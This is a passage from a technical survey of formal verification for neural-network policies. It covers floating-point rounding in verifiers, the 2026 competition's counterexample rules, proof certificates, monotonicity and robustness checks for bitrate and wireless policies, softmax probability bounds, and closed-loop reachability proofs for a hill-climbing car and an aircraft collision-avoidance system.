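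The user also needs a value for $e$. In 32-bit arithmetic, each operation changes its result by a factor of at most $1 \pm u$, where $u = 2^{-24}$, or about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ (apart from overflow and extremely small results). In a weighted sum of $n$ values plus a constant, each term goes through at most $n + 1$ roundings, whatever the order of addition. Errors from the previous layer also pass through the weights. If hidden value $h_k$ may be off by $e_k$, the error in score $i$ is at most about

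$$e_i \approx \sum_k |w_{ik}|\, e_k + (n+1)\,u \Big( \sum_k |w_{ik} h_k| + |b_i| \Big).$$

A ReLU never enlarges an error, so the user can apply this formula layer by layer, using the limits from bound propagation in place of the $h_k$. For example, if the absolute values of the terms in the last layer of an ACAS Xu network, which has 50 inputs, add up to 100, that layer alone contributes an error of up to about 0.0003, and the margin must exceed 0.0006.

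This calculation takes only one more pass through the network, but it assumes that every rounding goes the wrong way. In a deep network the resulting $e$ may be far larger than any error that occurs, so some safe networks will fail the test.

For a never-choose property, the designer can put the safeguard in the program instead. Suppose a verifier has proved only that some rival beats action $i$ at every input in the region, however narrowly. Rounding can then put $i$ ahead of that rival, but by less than $2e$. If the program subtracts slightly more than $2e$ from the computed score of $i$ before comparing, it never takes that action in the region. The subtraction also makes the agent slightly less likely to take action $i$ elsewhere, where it may be the right choice.

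### Three extra actions and a missing one

Verifiers also use floating-point arithmetic, so they can make mistakes about the exact network too. *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) documents a case in detail. The network drives a car that is too weak to climb a hill directly and has to rock back and forth to gain speed. Its inputs are the car's position and velocity, and it can accelerate the car left, accelerate it right or do neither.

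They divided the possible states into 341,523 rectangular cells and listed the actions that the network could take in each one. This amounts to checking three never-choose properties per cell, or just over a million in total. They did it in three ways:

| Method | Possible actions found, over all cells | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random samples per cell | 344,126 | 173 seconds |
| ReluVal | 344,127 | 73 seconds |
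| Reluplex | 344,130 | 16 hours |

The totals are only slightly larger than the number of cells, so in over 99% of cells the network can take just one action. Sampling missed one real action. Reluplex reported three actions that do not occur, because it accepted inputs just outside a cell. Julian and Kochenderfer eliminated these errors by reducing the tolerance at the boundaries.

The action lists were the first step in a proof that the car always reaches the top. An extra action in a list adds possible paths, which can make the proof fail but cannot make it wrong. A missing action can make the proof wrong, because it leaves out a path the car might take. Sampling was right about all but one of more than 344,000 actions, and its one error was a missing action.

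Comparing the methods also helps check the queries. The paper states that the network takes the action with the highest score, but it describes a query in which the target action scores lower than all the others, which would find the cells where an action can come last. The verifiers' totals almost match the sampled total, so the software presumably used the correct inequality.

To limit rounding error, Reluplex uses 64-bit numbers, measures the accumulated error after every 5,000 steps of its linear solver, and rebuilds its equations if the error exceeds $10^{-6}$. This makes a false proof less likely but does not rule it out. Using exact fractions would rule it out, but is typically at least ten times slower.

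Tools that propagate bounds can account for rounding error with less computation by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up. With three digits, 100.4 would become the interval from 100 to 101. This makes the intervals slightly wider but ensures that they always contain the exact values. In the competition report by Ladner and colleagues, PyRAT's developers state that their tool is sound under floating-point arithmetic on ordinary processors. They do not make this claim for graphics processors, which they use for larger networks.

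### What counts as a counterexample

Rounding also makes it harder to judge a claimed counterexample. Before 2026, the annual verification competition accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints by up to a fixed tolerance. Loosening the constraints in this way can make a true property count as false. Suppose that some rival action beats a forbidden action by 0.00005 at every input in the region, so the property is true. With a tolerance of 0.0001 on the outputs, every one of those inputs would still count as a counterexample. The rules would then accept both a proof of the property from one tool and a counterexample from another.

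For 2026, the organisers allowed no tolerance on the inputs. They ran each claimed counterexample through a fixed version of a standard program, ONNX Runtime, and sorted the results into three classes:

- *Correct*: the input is in the region and the computed outputs violate the property exactly. The tool gets full points, and any tool that reported a proof loses points.
- *Correct with tolerance*: the input is in the region, but the outputs miss a violation by up to 0.0001. The tool gets full points, and tools that reported a proof keep theirs.
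- *Incorrect*: anything else. The tool loses points.

The middle class protects tools whose arithmetic differs slightly from the reference program's, but a fixed tolerance cannot suit every network. Near 1,500, for example, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 0.00012 apart, which is more than the tolerance.

Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference run is subject to rounding. Rounding could reverse which of two nearly equal outputs is larger, and a tool with a correct proof about the exact network would then lose points. Penalizing the tool is reasonable if the aim is to check the network as it runs, but another program or processor might give the opposite result.

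### Wrong answers on comparison properties

Two of the 2026 benchmarks consist mostly or entirely of comparisons. One is ACAS Xu, where every property except the first compares scores. The other uses small networks that sort sentences into two classes, for example to recognise when someone is asking a chatbot whether it is human. The property is that the positive class wins throughout a box. Four tools received penalties on these benchmarks:

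| Tool | ACAS Xu (186 instances) | Sentences (1,080 instances) |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 46 | 661 |
| NeuralSAT | 0 | 86 |
| nnenum | 1 | 54 |
| ACT | 3 | 0 |

The penalty totals also include invalid or missing counterexamples, such as those from Agate's output bug, so a penalty does not necessarily mean a false proof.

ACT's three errors on ACAS Xu were false alarms, because other tools proved all three properties. If the instances follow the usual order, these are properties 5, 9 and 10, each of which requires the network to always choose a particular advisory. Expressing a violation of these properties requires an "or", which is not needed for properties 1 to 4, where ACT made no errors. This suggests a mistake in handling "or" rather than a rounding error. The evidence is not conclusive, because ACT proved 35 image-classification instances that also require an "or".

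The penalties for NeuralSAT and nnenum on the sentence networks are harder to explain. The strict input rule may have contributed. Searches for counterexamples often end at the edge of the input box, and rounding can move a point on the edge outside the box. For instance, the 32-bit number closest to 0.1 is about 0.1000000015, which is outside a box whose upper limit is 0.1.

The competition penalizes a false proof only if some tool finds a valid counterexample. On 200 instances with small image-recognition networks called vision transformers, ACT reported a proof every time, while the next best tool reported 123. No tool found a counterexample, so ACT received full points. All its proofs may be correct, but the competition had no way to check them on instances that no other tool could prove.

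### Proofs that another program can check

Counterexamples are easy to check, but a user who receives the verdict "proved" has to trust the verifier's code. Vibecheck, the AI-written verifier, received no penalties in 2026, which is encouraging but does not show that its code is free of errors.

Alternatively, the verifier can output a *certificate*, a record of its reasoning that a much simpler program can check. In the three-action example, a violation requires both $-0.1 \geq x$ and $-0.1 \geq -x$. Adding the two inequalities gives $-0.2 \geq 0$, which is impossible. The certificate only has to contain the instruction "multiply each inequality by 1 and add them". Any set of linear inequalities with no solution has multipliers that produce a contradiction like this.

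For a ReLU network, the certificate is a tree. Each branching point divides the problem into two cases, one where a particular node is active and one where it is inactive, and each branch ends with a list of multipliers. The checker confirms that the cases cover every possibility and that each list produces a contradiction. It can use exact fractions because it does not have to search for a proof. The checker would then reject any proof that a rounding error in the verifier had made invalid.

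The main drawback of certificates is their size. Reluplex's hardest ACAS Xu property took about 1.5 million splits, so a certificate for it would contain about as many lists of multipliers. The verifier must also record the splits and multipliers as it runs, and the checker must itself be correct, though it can be a far shorter program. Ladner and colleagues name mandatory certificates for proofs as a long-term goal of the competition.

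A certificate of this kind removes the need to trust the verifier, but it concerns the exact network, so the user still needs a margin above $2e$ for the deployed program.

### Correct proofs about the wrong network

Manino and colleagues report that rounding differences in neural networks are large enough to invalidate many verifiers' safety proofs, and warn that an attacker could exploit this. A network with one hidden node shows how. Let $x$ be between 1 and 2, and let

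$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(x + 2^{30}), \qquad y_0 = 0.5, \qquad y_1 = h - 2^{30}.$$

In exact arithmetic, $y_1 = x$, so action 1 always wins by at least 0.5. But 32-bit floating-point numbers just above $2^{30}$ are 128 apart, so the program rounds $x + 2^{30}$ back to $2^{30}$, gets $y_1 = 0$ and takes action 0 at every input. A verifier that uses 64-bit numbers would not detect this error, even if it produced a perfect certificate. The error does show up in the formula for $e$, because the constant $2^{30}$ makes $e$ more than 100.

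Part of the difficulty is that a query may not specify which arithmetic the network uses. The first version of the VNN-LIB language had no way to specify it. In version 2.0, the user declares a number type for every input and output. The earlier example used `real`; replacing it with `float32` would make the query about the network in 32-bit arithmetic.

This requires the user to add one word and removes an ambiguity, but it does not make a solver take rounding into account. A `float32` query has an exact meaning only if someone has defined what the network file computes, down to the order of addition, and ONNX files do not contain that much detail. Roy and colleagues note that a working group formed in 2024 to define the meaning of part of ONNX, but had not announced a release date by 2026.

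### Verifying the code itself

The most direct approach is to verify the program that actually runs. Software verifiers analyse source code and can follow each rounding step, so a correct proof covers the number format and the order of operations. The proof still depends on assumptions about external code, such as the mathematical library that computes functions like tanh.

Manino and colleagues tested eight such tools on 912 C programs, ranging from single activation functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. They knew the right answer for each program in advance. For some of the simplest functions, they found it by trying every input, which is feasible for a single 32-bit number because it has about 4.3 billion possible values. This would not be feasible for an ACAS Xu network, whose five inputs would have about $10^{48}$ combinations.

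On average, the tools gave the right verdict on 11% of the programs and a wrong one on 3%, so about one in five of their verdicts was wrong. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. Giving them explicit code for the mathematical functions made little difference.

Most of the tools did much better in 2024 than in 2023, after the release of an earlier version of the benchmark, and the new version has been part of the main software verification competition since 2026. For now, though, proving a margin above $2e$ is more practical for a complete policy network, provided that the deployed program uses the arithmetic assumed in calculating $e$.

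## Comparing the actions chosen at two different inputs

Every property so far specifies an action in advance, such as "never turn right here". For many policies, nobody can say in advance which action is right. In reinforcement learning, as Zangooei and colleagues point out, there is no list of correct actions to check against. The designers of a video player may not know which bitrate is best in a given state, but they know how its choices should relate to each other. If the measured network speed rises and nothing else changes, the player should not switch to a lower bitrate. This is a *monotonicity* property. A *robustness* property says that small changes in the input, such as measurement noise, should not change the action much.

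### One known input, or every input in a range

Robustness around a single known input is an always-choose property on a small box around that input. A proof of this property covers only that box, and someone has to pick which inputs to check.

To cover a whole region $\mathcal{X}$, write $\pi(x)$ for the action the policy takes at $x$, and require

$$\forall x, x' \in \mathcal{X}: \quad \|x - x'\|_\infty \leq \delta \;\Rightarrow\; \pi(x) = \pi(x'),$$

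where $\|x - x'\|_\infty$ is the largest change in any one input. No single input can now violate the property. As Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, explain, a counterexample is a pair of nearby inputs with different outcomes. Computer scientists call a requirement on pairs of runs a 2-safety property. The standard way to check one, which *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) applies to neural networks, is to join the program to a copy of itself.

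Only a constant policy can satisfy the formula above. Any two inputs in a box can be connected by a series of steps no longer than $\delta$. The formula requires the action to stay the same across each step, so the policy must choose the same action at both inputs. A robot policy that turns left at some inputs and right at others therefore always violates the formula.

The requirement therefore needs some slack, which can mean allowing small changes in the scores or, if the actions are ordered numbers, in the action. Boetius and Leue also describe a version in which the network has an extra output that flags an input as unreliable, and pairs containing a flagged input are exempt. A robot could switch to a simpler program whenever the network flags an input.

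### The forerunner from 2017

The Reluplex paper already contained a check of this type, called "global adversarial robustness". Katz and colleagues took two copies of a network, kept their inputs within $\delta$ of each other, and checked whether any score could differ by more than $\epsilon$ between the copies.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues could prove properties comparing two inputs only for small networks. Their 2017 follow-up, *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, put the limit at a few dozen nodes, compared with several hundred for checks around one input. Comparing two inputs requires a second copy of the network, which doubles the number of ReLU nodes. The check also covers a larger input region, so fewer nodes stay active or inactive throughout it and more case splits are needed.

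The check also concerns scores, which are only loosely related to the choice of action. If two actions score 5.00 and 4.99, a change of 0.01 in each can reverse their order. Conversely, adding $100x$ to every score changes no choice but can make the scores fail the check. A proof still shows that the action cannot change wherever the best score leads by more than $2\epsilon$.

### One query for each forbidden pair

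diffRL, the tool that Zangooei and colleagues built, compares the actions themselves. It handles policies whose actions are ordered, such as bitrates, and properties of the form

$$\forall x \in \mathcal{X} \;\; \forall s \in \mathcal{S}: \quad f\big(\pi(x),\, \pi(x+s)\big) \leq d.$$

Here $s$ is the change in the input, $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed changes, and $d$ is the tolerance. Number the actions from lowest to highest, and let $a$ be the action at $x$ and $a'$ the action at $x + s$. For robustness, $f = |a - a'|$ and every input may move by up to $\epsilon$ either way. For "the action should not fall when this input rises", $f = a - a'$ and only that input may move, by between 0 and $\epsilon$. (The paper prints $a' - a$ here, which would limit rises instead of falls, but its list of queries has the right direction.)

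The property is hard to verify because $\pi$ returns the position of the best score, an operation that verifiers do not support. An earlier version, *Towards Verifying Monotonicity and Robustness Properties for Domain-Specific DRL Algorithms* (Zangooei, Arashloo and Boutaba, 2023), gave each action a variable that is 1 if the action has the best score and 0 otherwise. The whole property can then be written as one mixed-integer program, which Gurobi can solve, but the interfaces of the specialised verifiers did not support such variables. Gurobi took 0.87 seconds with two hidden layers of 32 nodes and could take hours with larger layers.

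diffRL instead fixes both actions before it calls a solver. For each forbidden pair, it asks whether action $i$ can be best in the base copy while action $j$ is best in the shifted copy:

$$\exists x \in \mathcal{X},\, s \in \mathcal{S}: \quad y_i(x) \geq y_t(x) \;\text{ and }\; y_j(x+s) \geq y_t(x+s) \quad \text{for every } t.$$

This is two never-choose queries joined by a link between their inputs, and it contains only linear conditions on scores.

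Leaving ties aside, the property fails exactly when at least one of these queries has a solution. Each choice of $x$ and $s$ produces exactly one pair of actions, and the property fails if and only if some choice produces a forbidden pair. The list of forbidden pairs is finite, so the queries can cover all of them.

For six bitrates, suppose that a rise in network speed must never lower the bitrate by more than two levels. The forbidden pairs are:

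| Bitrate level at $x$ | Forbidden at $x + s$ |
|---|---|
| 720p | 240p |
| 1080p | 240p, 360p |
| 1440p | 240p, 360p, 480p |

That makes six queries. Robustness also forbids the same jumps upwards, for 12 queries in total. In general, with $k$ actions and a smallest forbidden jump of $g$ levels, there are $(k-g)(k-g+1)/2$ queries in each direction. Zangooei and colleagues describe this setting as $d = 3$ and forbid changes of "more than $d$" levels, but their six pairs include falls of exactly three levels.

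Half of the robustness queries are nearly redundant. If both inputs must lie in the region, swapping the copies turns a solution for $(i, j)$ into one for $(j, i)$, so six queries would be enough. diffRL's full set also covers shifted inputs that fall just outside the region.

Here is such a query in version 2.0 of VNN-LIB. For a policy with one input and three actions, it asks whether the choice can fall from action 2 to action 0 when the input rises by at most 0.01:

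```
(declare-network base
  (declare-input X real [1])
  (declare-output Y real [3]))
(declare-network shifted
  (equal-to base)
  (declare-input U real [1])
  (declare-output V real [3]))

(assert (>= X[0] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (>= (- U[0] X[0]) 0.0))
(assert (<= (- U[0] X[0]) 0.01))
(assert (and (>= Y[2] Y[0]) (>= Y[2] Y[1])))
(assert (and (>= V[0] V[1]) (>= V[0] V[2])))
```

Replacing `equal-to` with `isomorphic-to` declares a network with the same structure but different weights. Roy and colleagues intend this for comparing a network with its retrained or compressed version.

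Bounding can easily lose the link between the two inputs, much as it could lose the link between two scores earlier. Suppose the score is $y = 3x$ and the inputs are $x$ and $x + s$, with $x$ between 0 and 1 and $s$ between 0 and 0.01. Bounding the two copies separately gives intervals of 0 to 3 and 0 to 3.03, which allow the score to fall by 3, although it actually changes by $3s$ and so never falls. A tool can avoid this loss by bounding the change at each node directly. If the input to a ReLU changes by between $a$ and $b$, its output changes by between $\min(a, 0)$ and $\max(b, 0)$, whatever state the node is in. Boetius and Leue list bounding differences and interleaving the two copies as promising ways to speed up such checks.

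### Ties can refute a monotone policy

The queries use $\geq$, so at a tie they count every tied action as chosen. Proofs therefore hold under any tie-breaking rule, but refutations are less reliable, especially for monotonicity.

Suppose a video player picks 240p when the network speed is below 0.5 and 720p when it is above. It never picks a lower resolution as the speed rises. But the query for 720p at speed $x$ and 240p at speed $x + s$ requires $x \geq 0.5$ and $x + s \leq 0.5$ with $s \geq 0$, which has the solution $x = 0.5$, $s = 0$. Both copies of the network then receive the same input, and the query allows them to break the tie differently.

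As printed, a monotonicity query has a solution whenever its two actions tie for best anywhere in the region. With no tolerance, the queries would refute every policy that takes more than one action in the region, because the areas where it takes different actions must meet somewhere. Strict inequalities in both copies avoid these false alarms but can miss a violation that occurs only at a tie. For an exact check, the user can apply the deployed tie-breaking rule to both copies, with the same mix of $>$ and $\geq$ as for a single input.

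This hardly matters for robustness. Very close to an input where two actions tie, there are usually inputs where each is the unique best action, so the policy's choice really does change between nearby inputs.

Boetius and Leue make the opposite choice and treat the outcome as unchanged if some action is among the best at both inputs. Suppose that actions 0 and 1 both score 1 at the first input, but score 0 and 1 respectively at the second. An agent that breaks ties by lowest index switches from action 0 to action 1, but a proof could miss this switch because action 1 is among the best at both inputs.

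### What the tolerance lets through

Without a tolerance, monotonicity over small steps implies monotonicity over large ones. If no rise of 0.01 lowers the bitrate, then a rise of 0.5 doesn't either, because it consists of 50 rises of 0.01.

With a tolerance of two levels, comparisons between nearby speeds can no longer be chained to rule out large drops in bitrate across the whole range. Imagine a player that picks 1440p on the slowest connections and moves down one level at a time as the connection improves, until it picks 240p on the fastest. This is the reverse of the desired behavior, but the player would pass all six queries as long as each level covers a band of speeds wider than 0.01, because no single step would lower the bitrate by three levels.

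Zangooei and colleagues warn that a policy which always chooses the same action also passes, and they recommend these properties as safety checks for policies that already earn good rewards. High rewards would probably rule out the backwards player. A property that forbids every fall in bitrate would rule it out by proof, and checking it for six bitrates takes only 15 queries, provided that the inequalities are strict.

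### Video streaming

The first of the three policies they tested was Pensieve, which chooses among six video bitrates. It has 25 inputs, including the speeds and download times of the last eight segments and the amount of video in the buffer. They tried hidden layers of 64 and 128 nodes, with about 27,000 and 103,000 parameters. Three properties had to hold for input changes of up to 0.01:

- a faster network should not lower the bitrate
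- a fuller buffer should not lower the bitrate
- small changes to the inputs should not move the bitrate far in either direction

Each query had a limit of 600 seconds. Marabou could not read this network's structure, which left Gurobi and α,β-CROWN. For the fully trained larger network on the full input range, Zangooei and colleagues report these results:

| Property | Proved | Refuted | Timed out |
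|---|---|---|---|
| Fuller buffer | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Robustness | 4 | 2 | 6 |

Both properties therefore fail (subject, for the buffer property, to the doubt about ties).

Most queries finished when each input stayed within the middle 60% or 80% of its range, but these limits cover a small part of the full region. Six inputs list the available bitrates and stay fixed, so 19 inputs vary. Keeping each of those to 60% of its range covers $0.6^{19}$, or about 0.006%, of the full region's volume, and 80% covers about 1.4%. The middle 60% also leaves out the lowest fifth of buffer levels, where a bad choice is most likely to interrupt the video.

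On the network-speed property, the smaller network had about 45% fewer timeouts than the larger one and earned almost the same reward. For the larger network, about 60% of the queries that were settled at all were settled by only one of the two engines. Some queries proved at one stage of training were refuted at a later stage, so a proof about a half-trained policy may not hold for the final one.

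### Wireless allocation

CMARS divides the radio capacity of a mobile network among groups of users. It has 19 inputs and chooses how many blocks of capacity one group gets. The tested versions had two or three hidden layers of 32 nodes and 15 or 30 actions. Two monotonicity properties required that a group's share not rise when other groups need more, and not fall when the group's own signal gets worse. The third property was robustness. Only jumps of at least 8 blocks out of 15, or 16 out of 30, counted as violations. The earlier formula therefore gives 28 or 105 queries for each monotonicity property and twice as many for robustness.

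The robustness results show how much the best solver depends on the network. Each entry gives the queries proved, refuted and timed out:

| Policy | Gurobi | Marabou | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, 15 actions | 42 / 14 / 0 | 12 / 13 / 31 | 38 / 10 / 8 |
| 2 layers, 30 actions | 208 / 2 / 0 | 110 / 1 / 94 | 208 / 2 / 0 |
| 3 layers, 15 actions | 0 / 24 / 32 | 0 / 41 / 15 | 0 / 17 / 39 |
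| 3 layers, 30 actions | 189 / 4 / 17 | 169 / 4 / 37 | 186 / 2 / 22 |

Marabou's published counts for the second policy add up to 205 instead of 210. Gurobi settled every query on the two-layer networks. On the three-layer network with 15 actions, Marabou found far more violations than the other tools. α,β-CROWN might do better on a graphics processor, which it is designed to use, since the paper lists only an ordinary server processor.

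All four policies fail the robustness property, including the one with 208 of 210 queries proved. The share of queries refuted counts pairs of actions, not how many inputs lead to each pair, so it is not a violation rate.

In one counterexample for the two-layer policy with 30 actions, there is little traffic, few devices are active, and no group has recently missed its service guarantees. The policy allocates 3 blocks, but changing the inputs by at most 0.001 makes it allocate 29. A test on recorded traffic would probably miss this pair of inputs.

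The monotonicity refutations are harder to interpret. Gurobi resolved every query on the two-layer networks. With 15 actions, it refuted 7 queries for each monotonicity property and 14 for robustness. With 30 actions, it refuted 1 for each monotonicity property and 2 for robustness. Ties alone would produce this pattern, because a tie between two distant actions gives one solution for each monotonicity property and two for robustness. Real violations could also produce it, if every pair of distant actions that meet also breaks both monotonicity rules somewhere. Running the policy on both inputs of each reported pair would show whether the violations are real.

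### Congestion control

Aurora controls how fast a computer sends data over a network. Its nine inputs are three measurements from each of the last three steps, and its layers have 128 nodes. The original Aurora used tanh activations, so Zangooei and colleagues tested a retrained version with ReLUs.

Aurora's action is a real number. A positive action raises the sending rate and a negative one lowers it. The network has a single output $y$, which is the mean of the distribution from which the agent draws its action. There is no best score to find and no list of actions to pair up, so a property can compare the two copies' outputs directly. To check that better delivery of packets never turns an increase into a decrease, the solver looks for

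$$y(x) \geq 0.25 \quad \text{and} \quad y(x+s) \leq -0.25,$$

where $s$ raises only the inputs that measure delivery, by up to 0.01. This takes one query. A second property does the same for falling delays, and robustness takes two queries, one for each direction of reversal. The threshold of 0.25 keeps the solver from reporting trivial changes around zero, but it also hides some large ones: a fall from 0.2 to −5 would not count.

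With each input limited to the middle 70% of its range, all three engines proved all three properties. On the full range, Gurobi found counterexamples to all three properties, and the other two engines timed out. With nine inputs, the middle 70% of each range makes up about 4% of the full region, so the proofs and the counterexamples are compatible.

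## Sampled actions and sequences of actions

The proofs so far assume that the agent always takes the action with the best score, and most of them cover a single decision. Many agents instead sample each action from their softmax probabilities, and nearly all agents make many decisions in a row.

### How a lead limits a probability

Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, mention that random choice can help to break symmetries and to cope with an environment that the agent can only partly observe. For example, two robots that meet in a corridor and follow the same fixed rule might dodge to the same side forever, but random choices would soon separate them.

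Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by $e^{y_i}$ gives the probability of action $i$ as

$$p_i = \frac{e^{y_i}}{\sum_j e^{y_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \neq i} e^{\,y_j - y_i}}.$$

Only the margins appear on the right. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, start from this form. If each rival $j$ leads action $i$ by at least $d_j$ at every input in a region, then throughout the region

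$$p_i \;\leq\; \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \neq i} e^{\,d_j}}.$$

A rival that may trail simply has a negative $d_j$. The margin limits from a comparison proof therefore also limit the probability. With a single rival, the bound gives:

| Lead of the rival | Probability per step, at most | Chance of at least one such action in 1,000 steps, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | practically 100% |
| 3 | 4.7% | practically 100% |
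| 5 | 0.67% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 0.0045% | 4.4% |
| 15 | 0.00003% | 0.03% |

The last column is $1 - (1-p)^{1000}$, the formula for independent steps. It is still a valid upper limit when the states depend on each other, provided the lead holds in every state the agent reaches and the agent makes a fresh random draw each time.

An agent that samples its actions can still take a forbidden action that the greedy policy has been proved never to choose. The proof shows only that some other action has a higher logit, which guarantees only that the forbidden action's probability is below 50%. If the forbidden action has a logit of 2.00 and the only other action has 2.01, the greedy agent never takes the forbidden action, but the sampling agent takes it 49.8% of the time.

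A proof with a large enough margin does carry over. A lead of $\ln(T/q)$ is enough to keep the total chance below $q$ over $T$ steps. For one in a million over 1,000 steps, that lead is 20.7, and each further factor of ten in $T/q$ adds 2.3. The scale of the scores also matters. Multiplying every logit by ten never changes the greedy choice, but it turns a lead of 1 into a lead of 10 and cuts the probability from 27% to 0.0045%.

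If different rivals beat the action at different inputs, separate limits on the margins are too weak, as they were for the greedy policy. In the earlier example with scores $-0.1$, $x$ and $-x$, each rival's margin over action 0 can fall to −0.9, and putting both values into the bound gives 55%. The average of the two margins is always 0.1, however, and for any $a$ and $b$

$$e^a + e^b \;\geq\; 2e^{(a+b)/2}.$$

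The sum in the denominator is therefore at least $2e^{0.1}$, and the probability is at most 31%. The probability reaches this bound at $x = 0$. So a sampling agent may take an action almost a third of the time even though its greedy version never takes it.

Bounding the logits separately also loses precision. Wei and colleagues note that subtracting separate limits always gives valid limits on the differences, but tighter ones may exist. In the first two-action example, the exact ranges of the scores, 0.5 to 2.5 and 0 to 1, put the probability of action 1 between 8% and 62%. The exact range of the margin, 0.5 to 1.5, puts that probability between 18% and 38%.

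### From action probabilities to a probability of failure

Bacci and Parker use limits on action probabilities to bound the chance that an agent reaches an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps. They need a model of the environment that gives the next state for each state and action. Their method works on whole regions of states:

1. For each action, find the highest and lowest logit in the region by mixed-integer programming.
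2. Turn these into an upper and a lower limit on the action's probability.
3. If the limits for some action are too far apart, split the region and start again on the pieces.
4. Apply each action to the whole region to get the regions the agent could reach next, and repeat.

The result is an *interval Markov decision process*, a model with finitely many states in which each transition has a range of probabilities instead of one value. A model checker (a program that explores such models exhaustively) then finds the highest probability of failure that these ranges allow, which is an upper bound on the true probability.

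Step 1 bounds each logit separately, so it has the weakness just described. Bounding the margins instead would have required no more programs on the test problems, which had two or three actions. With $k$ actions, the method solves $2k$ programs per region, while bounding every margin takes $k(k-1)$. For two actions, bounding the margins reduces the count from four to two, and for three actions both approaches take six.

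The paper's formula for step 2 also contains an error, presumably a misprint. An upper limit on an action's probability should combine its highest logit with the lowest logit $l$ of every other action, but the formula has $1 - l$ in place of $l$. If there are two actions, and the first has a logit of at most 2 and the second a logit of at least −5, the correct limit for the first is 99.9%, but the printed formula gives 1.8%.

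The policies had two hidden layers of 32 or 64 nodes. In the cruise-control task, a car must not run into the one ahead, and the best bound on the probability of a collision within seven steps was 3.1%. Coarser settings gave bounds of up to 62%. In one comparison, changing only the shape of the regions from boxes to octagons, which also have diagonal sides, lowered the bound from 62% to 12%. For a pendulum that the agent must keep upright, the bound was 5.7% over six steps. Most of the horizons were the longest the method could handle within three hours.

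Bacci and Parker report a failure probability of 0 over 20 steps for a bouncing ball that the agent must keep in motion. Softmax gives every action a probability above zero, so the failure probability can be exactly 0 only if no sequence of actions could have stopped the ball in that time. In that case, the result would not be due to the policy. Otherwise, the reported 0 is a very small probability rounded down.

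Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, avoid bounds altogether. They handle only environments with discrete states, so they can run the network on each state that the agent might reach and record the exact probabilities. The size of the network then hardly matters, but the number of states does. They also checked the greedy version of each policy, which allows a direct comparison:

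| Task | Measure | Greedy | Sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | reaches the other side | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Avoidance | collides within 100 steps | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Crazy Climber | ever collides | 0.0 | 1.0 |

In Crazy Climber, the player climbs a wall and dodges falling objects. The greedy policy never collides, while the sampled one eventually collides with probability 1.0. The measure has no time limit, so if a collision always remains possible, even a tiny chance per step adds up to certainty. The 1.0 therefore doesn't show whether the first collision comes after ten steps or a million. Sampling also increased the model from 8,192 to 40,960 states and the time from 146 to 1,313 seconds.

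### Following every possible action

A one-step proof is not enough even for a greedy agent, because each action changes the state in which the agent makes its next decision. The standard approach is *closed-loop reachability*, which computes every state that the policy and its environment can reach together.

Julian and Kochenderfer start from the lists of actions that they computed for each cell of the state space. Such a list is the cell's *possible-action set*, which contains every action that the network takes somewhere in the cell. The method then proceeds in steps:

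1. Start with all the cells that the system might begin in.
2. For each of these cells and each of its possible actions, compute a region that contains every state the system could be in one step later.
3. Collect all the cells that this region touches. They form the next reachable set.
4. Repeat from step 2.

The reachable set computed at each step may include extra states, but it always contains every state the system could be in. If it never contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for as many steps as the calculation covers.

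Their first example is the hill-climbing car from earlier. At each step its velocity changes by

$$0.0015(u + \delta) - 0.0025\cos(3p),$$

where $p$ is the position, $u$ is the action (−1, 0 or 1) and $\delta$ is a disturbance. The second term is gravity. The calculation starts with every cell, because the car may begin at any position and speed, and the reachable set shrinks until it contains only states at the goal. The car therefore always reaches the top.

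The main obstacle was that some cells could lead back to themselves. A slow car moves so little in one step that the region it can reach overlaps the cell it started in. In the model, the car could then stay in that cell forever, although a real car would slowly leave it. Julian and Kochenderfer split such cells until none could lead back to itself, which produced especially small cells at low speeds and near the bottom of the hill.

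The proof works for disturbances of up to 0.25, a quarter of the engine's full force. In 10,000 simulations where the disturbance always opposed the engine, the car still reached the goal at every level below 0.5. Between 0.25 and 0.5 the policy probably works, but the method is too coarse to prove it. Smaller cells might extend the proof to part of this range. Simulations with random disturbances showed no effect at any level, because the pushes cancelled out on average, so ordinary testing would not have revealed a limit.

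The second example is a simplified collision-avoidance system that tells a pilot to climb or descend. It has nine advisories and, as in ACAS Xu, a separate network for each previous advisory. An encounter starts 40 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation, and the policy fails if they are within 100 feet of each other vertically when that happens. Checking nine advisories in each of 3.65 million cells required 32.8 million Reluplex queries and took 175 hours of processor time.

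Julian and Kochenderfer proved that the aircraft never come that close, under fairly strict assumptions. The intruder flies level, and the pilot responds at once with an acceleration inside fixed limits, at most a third of gravity. When they allowed half of gravity, the computed reachable set overlapped the unsafe states and the proof failed. This does not show that a collision would occur, since the computed set also contains states that the aircraft cannot reach.

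The proof also failed when pilots could take up to three seconds to respond. The system can tell a pilot just below the intruder to descend while the pilot is still climbing and about to end up above it. The system then switches its advice to "climb", but by now the pilot has begun to follow the old instruction to descend. This can repeat until the aircraft meet. The proof succeeded again when the system could reverse its advice at most once. Checking single decisions could not have found this fault, because each advisory is sensible for the state in which the system issues it.

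### Cells with several possible actions

A cell on the boundary between two actions has both in its possible-action set, and the method assumes that either could occur anywhere in the cell. Suppose a robot approaches an obstacle that extends from −1.2 to 1.2 metres across its path. The robot's sideways position $x$ is between −0.5 and 0.5 metres. It moves 1.5 metres left if $x$ is negative and 1.5 metres right otherwise, so it always ends up at least 1.5 metres from the centre and misses the obstacle.

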